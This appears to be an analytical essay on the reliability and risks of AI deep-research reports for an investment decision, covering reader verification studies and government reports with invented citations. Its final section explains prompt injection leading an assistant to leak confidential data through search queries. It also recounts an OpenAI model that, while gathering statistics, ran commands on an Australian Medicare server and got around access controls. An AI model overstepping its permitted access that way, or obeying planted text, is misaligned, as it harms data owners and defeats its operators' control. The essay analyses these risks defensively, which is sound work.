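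For each test question, industry specialists would list in advance the facts that a competent report must contain. They would then check for each of the four failures separately, because an average score could hide the most important one, as the well-organised reports in *DeepScholar-Bench* did. Automatic judges could handle the volume, but the specialists would need to check enough of the verdicts to know how often the judges were wrong.

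To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one claim in twenty is wrong, the fund would need to check about sixty randomly chosen claims and find no errors. If it found any, it would need a larger sample. The claims should come from many reports, since the mistakes in one report may all come from the same bad source. The fund should also run each question several times, because Asta's references changed so much in four days.

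The developer could help by supplying a full record of each run, including pages the assistant read and discarded. Without one, the fund can see that the magazine story is missing but can't tell whether the assistant failed to find it or found it and left it out, and the two faults need different remedies. In the neighbouring field of automated scientific research, *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 24 systems and found that 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the execution traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run.

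The acceptable error rate depends on how the errors would affect the fund's decision. In the $50 million purchase, misjudging the chance of renewal by ten percentage points removed the case for buying, while a wrong founding date would have changed nothing. So the specialists should also record how often a mistake would have reversed the decision. An assistant that makes many trivial errors could be good enough for this work even if one that makes very few is unacceptable because they tend to concern the largest customer. The fund would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the developer replaced the model.

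## Whether readers check the reports before they decide

A mistake in the report does harm only if the analyst fails to catch it or correct for it. Suppose she reads the sentence saying that the customer will renew, which the report based on the company's hopeful remark about its talks. She may not open the source, or she may open it and not notice that the remark is weaker than the sentence. If she does notice, she may lower her estimate of the chance of renewal and advise against buying, or she may leave the estimate alone because the rest of the report looks good.

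Studies need to measure separately whether readers open a source, detect an error and change a decision. Readers may decide well after opening few links if the answers are right, or miss a problem despite opening many. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) counts as overreliance both accepting a system's wrong outputs and inappropriately handing it decisions. The paper adds that an answer can be partly correct, which makes overreliance harder to measure.

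### Opening the cited sources

The largest count of clicks comes from Google's AI summaries, the short answers above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses browsing that 900 American adults let researchers record in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced a summary. People clicked a link cited in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one.

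They also clicked ordinary search results less often when the page had a summary, in 8 per cent of visits compared with 15 per cent when it had none. The summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google produced a summary for 53 per cent of searches of ten words or more but only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words, and someone who types a full question may want a quick answer whether or not a summary appears.

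Google rejected the findings, complaining of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as quoted in PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Google has a commercial interest, but Pew's method has gaps. The researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some people may have seen a different summary in March, or none. They also counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. These gaps could change the 1 per cent figure somewhat, but they probably don't hide a widespread habit of checking.

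The kind of information people were searching for matters more here. The median summary was 67 words long, and someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to look further, whereas an analyst with $50 million at stake has much more reason to do so.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine AI systems, study each answer and judge its accuracy, which gave the students a reason to check the references. The students received no instructions about references. The researchers recorded how often they clicked on one or hovered over it with the mouse, which opens a preview on most of the systems. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. The students' satisfaction mostly stayed above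 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor.

Twelve students are too few to give a reliable rate. They might also have been able to answer some of the questions already, such as why leaves change colour in the fall. And a reader can learn something from a source's name without touching the mouse.

It is also unclear whether the 12 per cent is a share of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if the students clicked 12 per cent of the references, they opened about one per answer, which is a modest spot check. If they clicked a reference in 12 per cent of the answers, they accepted about seven answers out of eight without opening any references.

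### Checking somewhere else

People can also check an answer without using its links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record the pages that 199 online participants visited while answering six multiple-choice questions. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. They could follow the answers' working links to sources, open a Google search with a button beneath the chatbot, or look anywhere else. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

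About two-thirds of the participants (136 of 199) looked something up for themselves, visiting at least one page outside the AI tools. Only 1 per cent of those visits came through the chatbot's links. Based on the averages in the paper, that is roughly 20 visits to a cited page across nearly 1,200 answers, which is close to Pew's rate. Counting only clicks on citations would therefore greatly underestimate how many participants checked.

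Browsing records from ordinary life also suggest that people use AI and search together. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, followed 308 Chrome users and compared the results with a larger American panel. People rarely used only an AI system in a session. They visited 20.8 different sites on average in sessions with both AI and a search engine, compared with 17.1 in sessions with search alone. In the larger panel, people visited more websites after they started using AI.

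None of this shows that they were checking the AI's answers. A session could last two hours and cover several tasks, and someone with a complicated problem might use every tool available. When people moved from one tool to the other and didn't go back, 60 per cent of the moves were from search to AI. This also suggests something other than checking, since someone checking a chatbot's answer would usually move from AI to search.

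Our analyst could catch the exaggerated remark about the talks by following the report's links, but could not discover the missing magazine story that way.

### Who checks, and whether it helps

Most participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were consistent about whether they checked the AI's answers. On the six questions, 82 visited pages outside the AI tools every time and 63 never did, leaving only 54 who checked some answers and not others. Yet when the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong.

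People were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already believed about chatbots. Those who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere, and those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to.

The number of ordinary web pages a participant visited had no detectable effect on accuracy. In the researchers' statistical model, however, the odds that a participant answered correctly were nearly eight times higher when the chatbot was right. Yazan and colleagues think participants fixed on the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, then accepted it once a single other source agreed.

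The researchers' choice of questions probably explains part of this result, because they deliberately picked ones on which online sources conflict. One asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. They counted Colombia as correct, but a Wikipedia page ranks Venezuela higher, so a participant who checked the chatbot's wrong answer could find support for it. A company's debt is easier to verify because the audited accounts settle it. Whether the customer will renew is more like the biodiversity question, since the analyst can find sources that support either answer.

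Participants who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, and the researchers suggest consulting other tools as a way to check a report. But participants did no better on questions where they used more AI tools than on those where they used fewer, so people who consult several tools may just be better at such questions.

Participants who knew chatbot terms such as "hallucination" and "token" answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found when they checked.

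A summary may also make errors harder to spot by leaving the reader knowing less about the subject. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. The results support the theory that people risk developing shallower knowledge from an AI synthesis than from web links, even when the core facts are the same, because they don't have to find and combine the sources themselves. An analyst who had read the company's filings would know better how its managers usually describe negotiations, and might be more suspicious of "will renew".

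People at home may well check less than the participants in these experiments did. Most people who began Yazan and colleagues' survey dropped out when they learned about the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that the extension was recording their visits, and the search button on every question reminded them that they could check.

### Errors that reach the decision

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors affect what people choose. Participants imagined they ran a delivery business in a city and needed to buy vehicles. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Every choice therefore had a correct answer and left no room for disagreement about values.

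Some participants used a conventional search engine, which returned links. The others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose and could compare two vehicles directly. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports 90 participants in this experiment.

The researchers gave everyone the same last task because it involved a vehicle that the AI tool usually got wrong. The tool tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the figure with the seats down. This made the roomier vehicle look like the smaller one.

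People who used the AI tool finished faster, made fewer searches and enjoyed the task more than people who used a search engine. Their choices were about as accurate when the tool was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. According to Yazan and colleagues' account of the study, they tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks.

An assistant could easily make the same kind of mistake with a company's accounts. A report might use total debt where the analyst needs net debt (total debt minus the company's cash), or the reverse. The number would look plausible and would appear in the cited filing, so to catch the mistake she would have to open the link and check the label as well as the number.

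In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave some users answers with colour-coded confidence highlighting that marked information likely to be wrong. These users spotted incorrect information much more often and made more accurate choices, while most other measures stayed the same. This suggests that many people in the first experiment failed to check because they didn't know which part of the answer to doubt.

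Highlighting can only help if it marks the right things. Spatharioti and colleagues cite research in which language models' confidence did not always match their accuracy, particularly on complex questions. They also describe a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting the code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code the model was unsure of. In a long report, readers might check unmarked sentences less carefully than they would without highlighting, as happened in the older experiments with automated cues.

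Other attempts to improve people's use of AI advice have had mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice. Interventions helped in seven of the studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

The tone of an answer can also affect whether people accept it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half the versions of the chatbot's answers began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When the chatbot was wrong, participants were more likely to agree with the friendly version, although only seven of the 199 mentioned friendliness when they explained their choices. Research reports are usually more formal, so this finding may matter more when the analyst discusses a report with the chatbot afterwards.

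### People who know the risk

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Researchers risk their reputations when they cite sources, so they might be more careful. For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 valid responses.

| Habit or experience | Share of those asked |
|---|---|
| Copies formatted references without checking them | 41.5% of 94 |
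| Cites papers that an AI tool suggested without reading them | 17.3% of 75 AI users |
| Sees invented references "often" or "very often" | 41.3% of 75 AI users |
| Does not check references thoroughly when reviewing a paper | 76.7% of 30 reviewers |
| Has never suspected an invented reference in a paper under review | 80.0% of 30 reviewers |

Many of these researchers know that AI tools invent references, but some still don't check them, much like the pilots who followed cues they knew could be wrong. Survey respondents also tend to exaggerate how careful they are. In this survey, 86.7 per cent claimed to verify references, which is hard to reconcile with the 41.5 per cent who copy them unchecked.

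Someone can know a paper well and still copy its formatted reference from Google Scholar without proofreading it, so the figures don't show that 41.5 per cent of researchers cite papers they haven't read. The 17.3 per cent who cite AI suggestions without reading them are closer to an analyst who accepts a report's sources on trust, but that is only 13 people.

Xu and colleagues also examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 published computer science papers and confirmed that 739, about one in 3,000, were invalid. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89 per cent in 2020–2024 to 1.61 per cent in 2025. One wrong title appeared in 16 separate papers, which suggests that the authors copied it from one another.

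So these habits had not filled the literature with invented sources. But reading is not the only possible reason, since most references in the sample probably came from people who already knew the work. The count also excludes the most common failure in AI reports, a real source that doesn't support the sentence citing it, because the researchers' software looked only for references whose titles it could not trace.

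### What a few clicks would catch

Checking at the rates above might catch few of a report's errors. Suppose the analyst's report has 60 claims with one citation each, and the sources support 80 per cent of the claims, leaving 12 unsupported. If she opens 12 per cent of the citations at random, or about seven, she should expect to open 0.12 × 12, or about 1.4, of the 12 bad ones. Even if she recognises every error she opens, more than ten would remain on average.

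The calculation overstates how many problems she would notice, because people often look at a page without seeing the problem. It also uses the 12 per cent figure from the students using ChatGPT, on the assumption that they opened that share of all the links. Some of the 12 unsupported claims may still be true.

She could do much better by choosing which claims to check. Suppose the case for buying depends on five of them: the company's debt, its profit growth, the price of its rivals' shares, the customer's share of sales and the chance of renewal. If these are as likely to be unsupported as the rest, on average one of the five will be unsupported. The table treats errors as independent.

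| What she checks | Links opened | Unsupported claims caught, on average | Chance that an error remains in the five key claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| About 12% at random, recognising every error | 7 | 1.4 | 62% |
| The five key claims, recognising half the errors | 5 | 0.5 | 41% |
| The five key claims, recognising every error | 5 | 1.0 | 0% |

Random checking catches the most errors, but hardly any of them matter to the purchase. Checking the five key claims takes fewer clicks and catches fewer errors, but it protects the decision far better, even if she recognises only half the errors she sees. If each claim takes five minutes to check, these five take 25 minutes. All 60 would take five hours, which is more time than she has.

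To do this, she has to know which claims the decision depends on. A balanced report that sets out the calculation would make that fairly clear. A report that opens with "The shares are attractive at this price" may not, and an analyst who hasn't worked out the value of the block herself might not realise how much depends on one customer. The key claims may also be less reliable than average, because systems tend to overstate their conclusions. She would still need to do her own search to find anything the report left out.

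### When it is reasonable not to check

People can have good reason not to check. Suppose half an hour of checking has a one in twenty chance of preventing a bad choice. If a bad choice of headphones would waste $30, the checking is worth $1.50 on average. In the share purchase, if the true chance of renewal is 50 per cent when the report implied 70, buying loses the fund $2.5 million on average, and a one in twenty chance of avoiding that loss is worth $125,000. So our analyst could be reckless to accept answers unchecked, even if doing so is sensible for most of the searches in Pew's data.

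Readers also have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right, because most checks will only confirm what they already believed. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues (2025) in which people used either Google or ChatGPT to choose the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse.

Checking can even do harm. According to Yazan and colleagues, Aslett and colleagues (2024) found in five experiments that searching online about a false or misleading article made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate it as true. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected correct answers. A fund that taught its analysts to distrust every report might miss good purchases this way.

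Being right most of the time is a weak defence of an AI system if people don't check its answers more when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answered medical questions with or without an AI system. Those with AI checked other sources less and gave less accurate answers. Web searches reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with AI were still less accurate than those without it.

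Experts may check in ways that none of these measures would capture. An analyst who knows the industry might see at once, without clicking anything, that the interest payments are too high for the reported debt. Someone counting her clicks would wrongly conclude that she had accepted the figure. But a little knowledge may make people overconfident. When the chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it. They were not experts, though, since average familiarity was only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

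Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The studies of AI answers and search described here mostly used short answers, and their participants were mostly students or people recruited online. None of these studies observed professionals using a full deep research report to decide something important. A long report gives readers more to check, but a person who waits half an hour for one may care more about whether it is right.

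A fund could study its analysts by giving them reports on past purchases with a few errors planted in the key claims. It would record separately whether each analyst opened the source, reported the error and changed her recommendation. If most never opened the source, the fund would know to set aside time for checking. If they opened it and missed the error, more time might not help, and they might need training in what to look for. If they reported the error but still recommended buying, the fund would have to find out whether they thought it was too small to matter or had already made up their minds.

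## AI-assisted reports that reached governments and clients with false sources

Government departments and large consulting firms have more people to check a report than an analyst working alone overnight, and several of those people usually approve it before anyone acts on it. In 2025 and 2026, three reports for governments passed this kind of approval even though they cited sources that did not exist.

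The consulting firm Deloitte wrote two of the reports. One reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia uses to automate penalties such as pausing welfare payments. The other was a ten-year plan for staffing the health service in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. South Africa's communications department published the third, a draft national policy on AI.

| | Australia | Newfoundland and Labrador | South Africa |
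|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepared it | Deloitte | Deloitte | Communications department |
| Who accepted it | Employment department | Health department | Cabinet |
| Who relied on it | The department, in fixing the penalty system | The province, in planning ten years of hiring | People commenting on the draft |
| Who found the errors | An academic and a newspaper | A local news outlet | A national news outlet |
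| What changed | References and a case summary, but no recommendations | No recommendation, as far as the firm has announced | The minister withdrew the whole draft |

### What the approvers checked

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released its correspondence with Deloitte under freedom of information law. In one letter (Department of Finance, 2025), Deloitte said the employment department had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. After finishing the review, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, for what it called publishing tasks. The team gave them a list of sources and had them complete draft citations in the right style and shorten a summary of a court case.

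If this account is right, the false references came from a task that most people would consider less risky than research or advice. But a tool that has to complete a citation may make up a plausible title or page number when it doesn't have the real one.

Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive wrote in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if someone read the output without comparing it with the sources, but Deloitte did not describe in either letter what the reviewers did.

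The client also looked closely at the footnotes. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that on 1 July, three days before Deloitte delivered the report, staff sent the firm twelve "formatting issues". Nine were broken links, of which three led to missing pages and six had a stray space in the address. But checking links can't expose an invented book that has no link, and the report cited two of those. The timetable gave Deloitte one day to deal with formatting and remove the "draft" watermark, with delivery due the next day.

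A dead link can be the first sign that a source is false, but the sender of the email did not ask Deloitte to confirm that the missing pages had ever existed.

In South Africa, a draft AI policy with fictitious sources reached Cabinet, which had approved it by 1 April 2026. The communications department published it on 10 April for two months of public comment (Nozulela, 2026, *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*). Cabinet ministers presumably don't look up journal articles and assume that the department has done so. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, later said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations were included without proper verification, according to Channel Africa's *SA's Draft AI Policy withdrawn as fictitious references exposed*. If he is right, Cabinet's approval gave the draft more authority without another check of its sources.

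### Who caught the errors

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors in the Australian report, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Tadros and Karp's newspaper, the *Australian Financial Review*, questioned Deloitte and the department on 22 August. Six of the report's footnotes cited pages of a book about Australia's welfare agency attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that it did not exist. Rudge may have found the book easier to doubt because Crawford works at the same university.

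That same day, Deloitte told the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. By 27 August the newspaper had found another error in the report's summary of the court case. The report quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders, but the orders had no such paragraphs. Deloitte had missed this error even though it had gone back to the report knowing that some of the sources were suspect.

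Someone, apparently at the department, then checked each reference and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review. The problems ranged from a misspelt name to works that the checker could not find. Deloitte had supplied two documents that named different journals for the same article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, but the checker marked both citations accurate. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections in February 2026, four months after the department published the corrected version.

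The Canadian errors went unreported for longer. Newfoundland and Labrador released its health plan on 29 May 2025, and The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* revealed the false citations that November. The South African errors were reported after about two weeks. *Malatsi withdraws SA's draft national AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) says News24 reported that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious. At least six of the draft's 67 sources were false.

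These outsiders could check the reports because they were public. Anyone who knew the subject could read them, and a journalist could ask a supposed author whether she had written a book. Our analyst's fund will keep its report on the block of shares confidential. If it cites a credit-rating notice that no agency issued, no outsider like Rudge will see it, so the fund has to catch the error itself.

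### What happened to the recommendations

Deloitte assured the Australian department in September 2025 that its corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, according to letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Rudge disagreed, telling Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". He was responding to a new note in the report's methodology about the tool that analysed computer code. Deloitte attributed the false citations to its later use of AI for publishing tasks, so they aren't direct evidence that the code analysis was wrong, but they give readers a reason to ask how carefully Deloitte checked it.

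Deloitte first proposed replacing all six citations of the invented book on the welfare agency with one real book chapter, without page numbers. For an invented article about choice and responsibility in social security, it proposed an article about how the Australian Information Commissioner's office is organised and another on regulation. If such different sources can support the same passage, the writer probably didn't get the passage from the source first cited. This partly supports Deloitte's claim that the recommendations could still hold without the false references, but it also means that those references had made the passages look better supported than they were.

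The report cited a real article by Carney, under a false title, for its recommendation that the department develop an overall strategy for building and managing the system. When the newspaper pointed out that Carney argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning overly rigid conditions on welfare, Deloitte replied that the apparent conflict was "largely academic" because the flexible system it proposed would leave room for human review. Even with the title corrected, a reader would have to compare the two arguments to judge whether the article supports the recommendation.

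The department had other reasons to be concerned about the penalty system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had separately found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful, according to Tadros and Karp. In the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), one senator calls Deloitte's work "wilful negligence", but the party also cites the report's doubts about the system's legality to argue for ending payment suspensions.

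The department's letter asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax. The Australian Greens report that the Department of Finance confirmed a refund of $97,587 at a Senate hearing. Press accounts can be confusing because they also give the price of the whole contract, sometimes in US dollars. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) gives that price as A$439,000, or US$289,000, so Deloitte returned about 22 per cent of it. The department justified its demand by the quality of the report and by Deloitte's failure to follow its own policy on telling clients about AI, and did not claim that any recommendation was wrong.

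In Newfoundland and Labrador, the false sources bore more directly on the advice. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte drew on invented papers for conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses. According to CTV News' *N.L. government pledges strict review on AI use after more false citations*, one of these papers supposedly compared the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province and overseas. A government deciding where to recruit would want that comparison, but a conclusion drawn from a nonexistent paper needs other evidence.

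Deloitte Canada said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations", as quoted in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The health department asked the firm to review the entire plan, according to The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations likely*, so Deloitte was left to check its own work. An independent reviewer could have removed each false source and checked whether other evidence supported the conclusions that relied on it. The plan contains more than 100 recommendations, and Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors* reports at least four citations of papers that don't exist. Those four could affect only a few recommendations or support an assumption behind many.

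South Africa's minister withdrew the draft policy on 26 April rather than keep the advice and repair the references. The comment period still had more than six weeks to run. He said the false sources had damaged the draft's "integrity and credibility", but didn't claim that any particular proposal was wrong. Withdrawing it was probably easier because it was still a draft. Newfoundland and Labrador had published its plan six months earlier, and the Australian department had begun work on the urgent problems that Deloitte identified.

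So the only one of these governments to abandon its report was the one that had not yet put it into effect. Our analyst has an even better opportunity to stop, because the fund can still decline the purchase. Once the fund has bought the shares, it can't return them to the seller if a source turns out to be false.

### What the discovered cases leave open

None of the cases clearly involves a deep research assistant. Deloitte's account of the Australian report describes the use of general AI tools for citations and a case summary. Two web addresses in the department's list of references end with website names followed by plus signs and numbers, which resemble the source labels in ChatGPT's answers when it searches the web. Someone may have copied those references from such an answer, possibly while completing the citations, but the labels don't show whether the person used deep research or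 an ordinary search.

Much less is known about the tools in the other two cases. Deloitte admitted that AI was involved in the Canadian plan, according to The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*. An investigation by the watchdog, a provincial accounting body, might have established how the firm used it, but FIPA's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report but watchdog says it can't* later reported that there would be no investigation. In South Africa, Malatsi asked his department's director-general to investigate and take action against anyone responsible, according to Cape Argus' *Minister Malatsi forced to withdraw AI policy after fabricated sources found* (2026). He himself gave only the explanation of the errors that he thought most likely.

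The cases probably overstate how often deep research assistants invent sources, since the models that Onweller and colleagues tested far more often cited real pages that did not support their claims. That kind of error is less likely to become news because it is harder to prove. A journalist can confirm that a book doesn't exist by asking its supposed author, but may need an expert to show that a report overstates what a real article found. A report that cites only real works could therefore contain worse unnoticed errors than the ones that embarrassed these governments.

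We also can't tell from these cases how often approval works, because they include only the bad drafts that reviewers missed. If 100 draft reports contained invented sources and reviewers caught 99 of them, the public would see one failure. The public would also see one failure if there were only one such draft and reviewers missed it.

The number of known cases also depends on who looks for them. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, reported problems in reports by EY, KPMG and PwC in 2026. Its findings may be right, but they need independent checking because the company has a commercial interest in them. They also can't show how many errors firms caught before publication.

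No one has shown that a government would have decided differently with accurate references. The unchanged recommendations in Australia don't prove that the errors were harmless, because Deloitte was defending its own work and the department was already using it. To find out, someone who had not seen the original conclusions would need to draw their own from the corrected evidence.

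## Whether the assistants stay confined to reading

A government can withdraw a bad report before anyone acts on it, and the analyst's fund can ignore one. That protects them only if the assistant did nothing but read while preparing the report. The protection can fail because reading has side effects, because the developer adds actions to the product, or because another AI system receives the report and acts on it.

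### What a search gives away

Suppose the analyst connects the assistant to the fund's private notes, which record that the fund would pay up to $50 million for the block but hopes to get it for $47 million. The assistant then searches the web for news about the seller. A search company receives each query, and a website receives a request for each page. None of this changes the fund's files, but if a query mentions the price, the search company learns something the fund wanted to keep secret.

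People also give away information in their search queries, but an analyst who writes her own queries knows which facts are confidential. The assistant writes dozens of queries with public and private material in the same context window, and it may include a private detail because that makes the search more precise.

Someone can also cause a leak on purpose. A language model receives both its instructions and the pages it reads as text, and it sometimes confuses them. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text on a page or in a file, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. Even an assistant without permission to send email can then leak information by including it in a search query. Planted text could also slant the report, for instance by leading the model to leave out a lawsuit.

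An assistant is therefore riskier when it can read both private documents and the open web than when it can read only one of them. If it reads only the fund's own files, it is less likely to encounter hostile text and has few ways to send anything out, while an assistant that reads only the web can reveal little beyond the question it was given. With access to both, it could be misled by text on a web page into sending the fund's private information to an outsider.

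OpenAI's developer documentation acknowledges the danger and says no automated filter can catch every case. When the data are sensitive, it recommends doing one run on the public web and then a second that can read private data but can't reach the web. It also tells developers to connect only to data servers they run or have audited, to log what the assistant sends, and to screen the links in a report before anyone opens them, since a web address can itself contain private information. Screening the links is awkward because readers check a report by opening them.

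For the analyst, the first run would cover filings, news and court records, and the second would compare the results with the fund's notes. But the second run can't follow up on anything it finds. If the notes mention a dispute with a supplier, she has to write a question that reveals nothing confidential and start a third run. This is slower, but it lets someone who knows what is secret decide what leaves the fund.

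OpenAI's general interface for developers asks for approval by default before each call to an outside data server, because the developer may not want to share what the call contains. For deep research, developers have to turn this approval off. OpenAI reasons that human review adds less here because searching and fetching are read-only. That is a good reason not to worry that a call will change something, but the call might still reveal information the developer doesn't want to share. Still, an analyst who had to approve sixty calls in one run would probably stop reading them well before the end.

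### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI system found a way to run commands on the server behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that provides totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was much more serious than sending a careless query. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the system's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, and it had trouble getting the figures.

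The case is relevant to research assistants because the system was doing an information-gathering task, not a test of its hacking skills. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions like those users might ask. The company expected the models to answer from published statistics.

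The system, though, was an experimental model for internal use, not a deep research product, and it did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It must also have been able to send requests it had written itself, whereas the only actions listed for the web tool in the developers' version of deep research are searching, opening a page and finding text within it.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for unauthorised access to several government websites during training and evaluation. The table is based on the company's own account.

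| Agency | What the models obtained | How they went beyond ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Ran commands and wrote files on the server |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | Used an access key that the system had left exposed |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Settings, logs and website metadata | Sent data requests through a public mapping tool |
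| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics that appear to have been public | Tried to get past access controls and failed |

OpenAI found no evidence that its models had read anyone's medical records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He said the activity at the other three agencies appeared entirely normal. OpenAI's later account was less reassuring about those agencies. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state websites.

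OpenAI's account changed too. In its first email to Services Australia, on 10 September, OpenAI said that a review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The statement of 28 September lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but the change is a reason to treat a developer's first description of an incident as provisional.

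Some of this behaviour resembles the persistence that makes a research assistant useful. In the search log OpenAI published for its first deep research model, the model considered looking for a cached copy when a page failed to load. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents used outside browsing and download services to fetch statistics. A determined human researcher might do either. Training that rewards a model for finding the answer probably encourages this persistence, but it may not teach the model when to give up unless the developer also penalises forcing a way in.

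The model took an external action when it created a small test file on the server, but the more serious intrusion was reading internal files that OpenAI had no permission to read. A rule against writing would not have covered that, so an assistant also needs a limit on where it can read.

OpenAI expected its models to use published statistics, but this one went beyond them. The company has since added network restrictions and monitoring. A network restriction can work even when a model ignores an instruction, because it blocks the request before it reaches the other server.

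### Products that read and products that act

OpenAI used to offer deep research, which wrote reports, separately from Operator, which clicked buttons and filled in forms in a web browser. In July 2025 the company combined them in ChatGPT agent. One reason was that Operator was poor at long analysis, while deep research couldn't use a website's controls or reach pages behind a login. So part of the reason to let a system act was that research sometimes requires it. An analyst who wants figures from a database may need the assistant to sign in, choose a date range and press a button.

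OpenAI suggested asking ChatGPT agent to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. That single request covers all four stages of automation, from finding recipes to placing an order. The company said the agent would ask permission before taking consequential actions, so the user still has some part in the last stage.

Deep research remained available as a separate mode, and OpenAI still limits it to the read actions of connected apps. That limit is firmer in some versions than in others. In the version for software developers, it is set by the tools the model can use. The model can search the web and files, run code to analyse data, and call outside servers that offer a search function and a fetch function. It can't call other functions that a developer has written, such as one that places an order. It therefore couldn't carry out an instruction to buy the shares, whether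 from the analyst or from a hostile web page.

Even this limit depends on whoever runs the outside server. "Search" and "fetch" are names for what the server is meant to do, but its operator could record every query or make the server do something else. Keeping the system read-only therefore depends partly on following OpenAI's advice to use trusted servers.

A developer can also avoid the limit by choosing another model. For other kinds of tools, OpenAI recommends its general o3 model, which it says can do multi-step research with some guidance. The fund could build an assistant on that model, give it permission to trade and still call it a research assistant.

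OpenAI promises on ChatGPT's help page that research won't use write actions, but it doesn't explain whether software blocks them or the model is only told to avoid them. Other limits clearly depend on permissions. OpenAI says that connecting an app doesn't override the restrictions set by the app's provider or the fund, and that the fund's administrators decide which staff can use deep research. But if the analyst's account can open every client's file, the assistant may be able to read them all. The fund might do better to give her a research account that can open only the files on this purchase.

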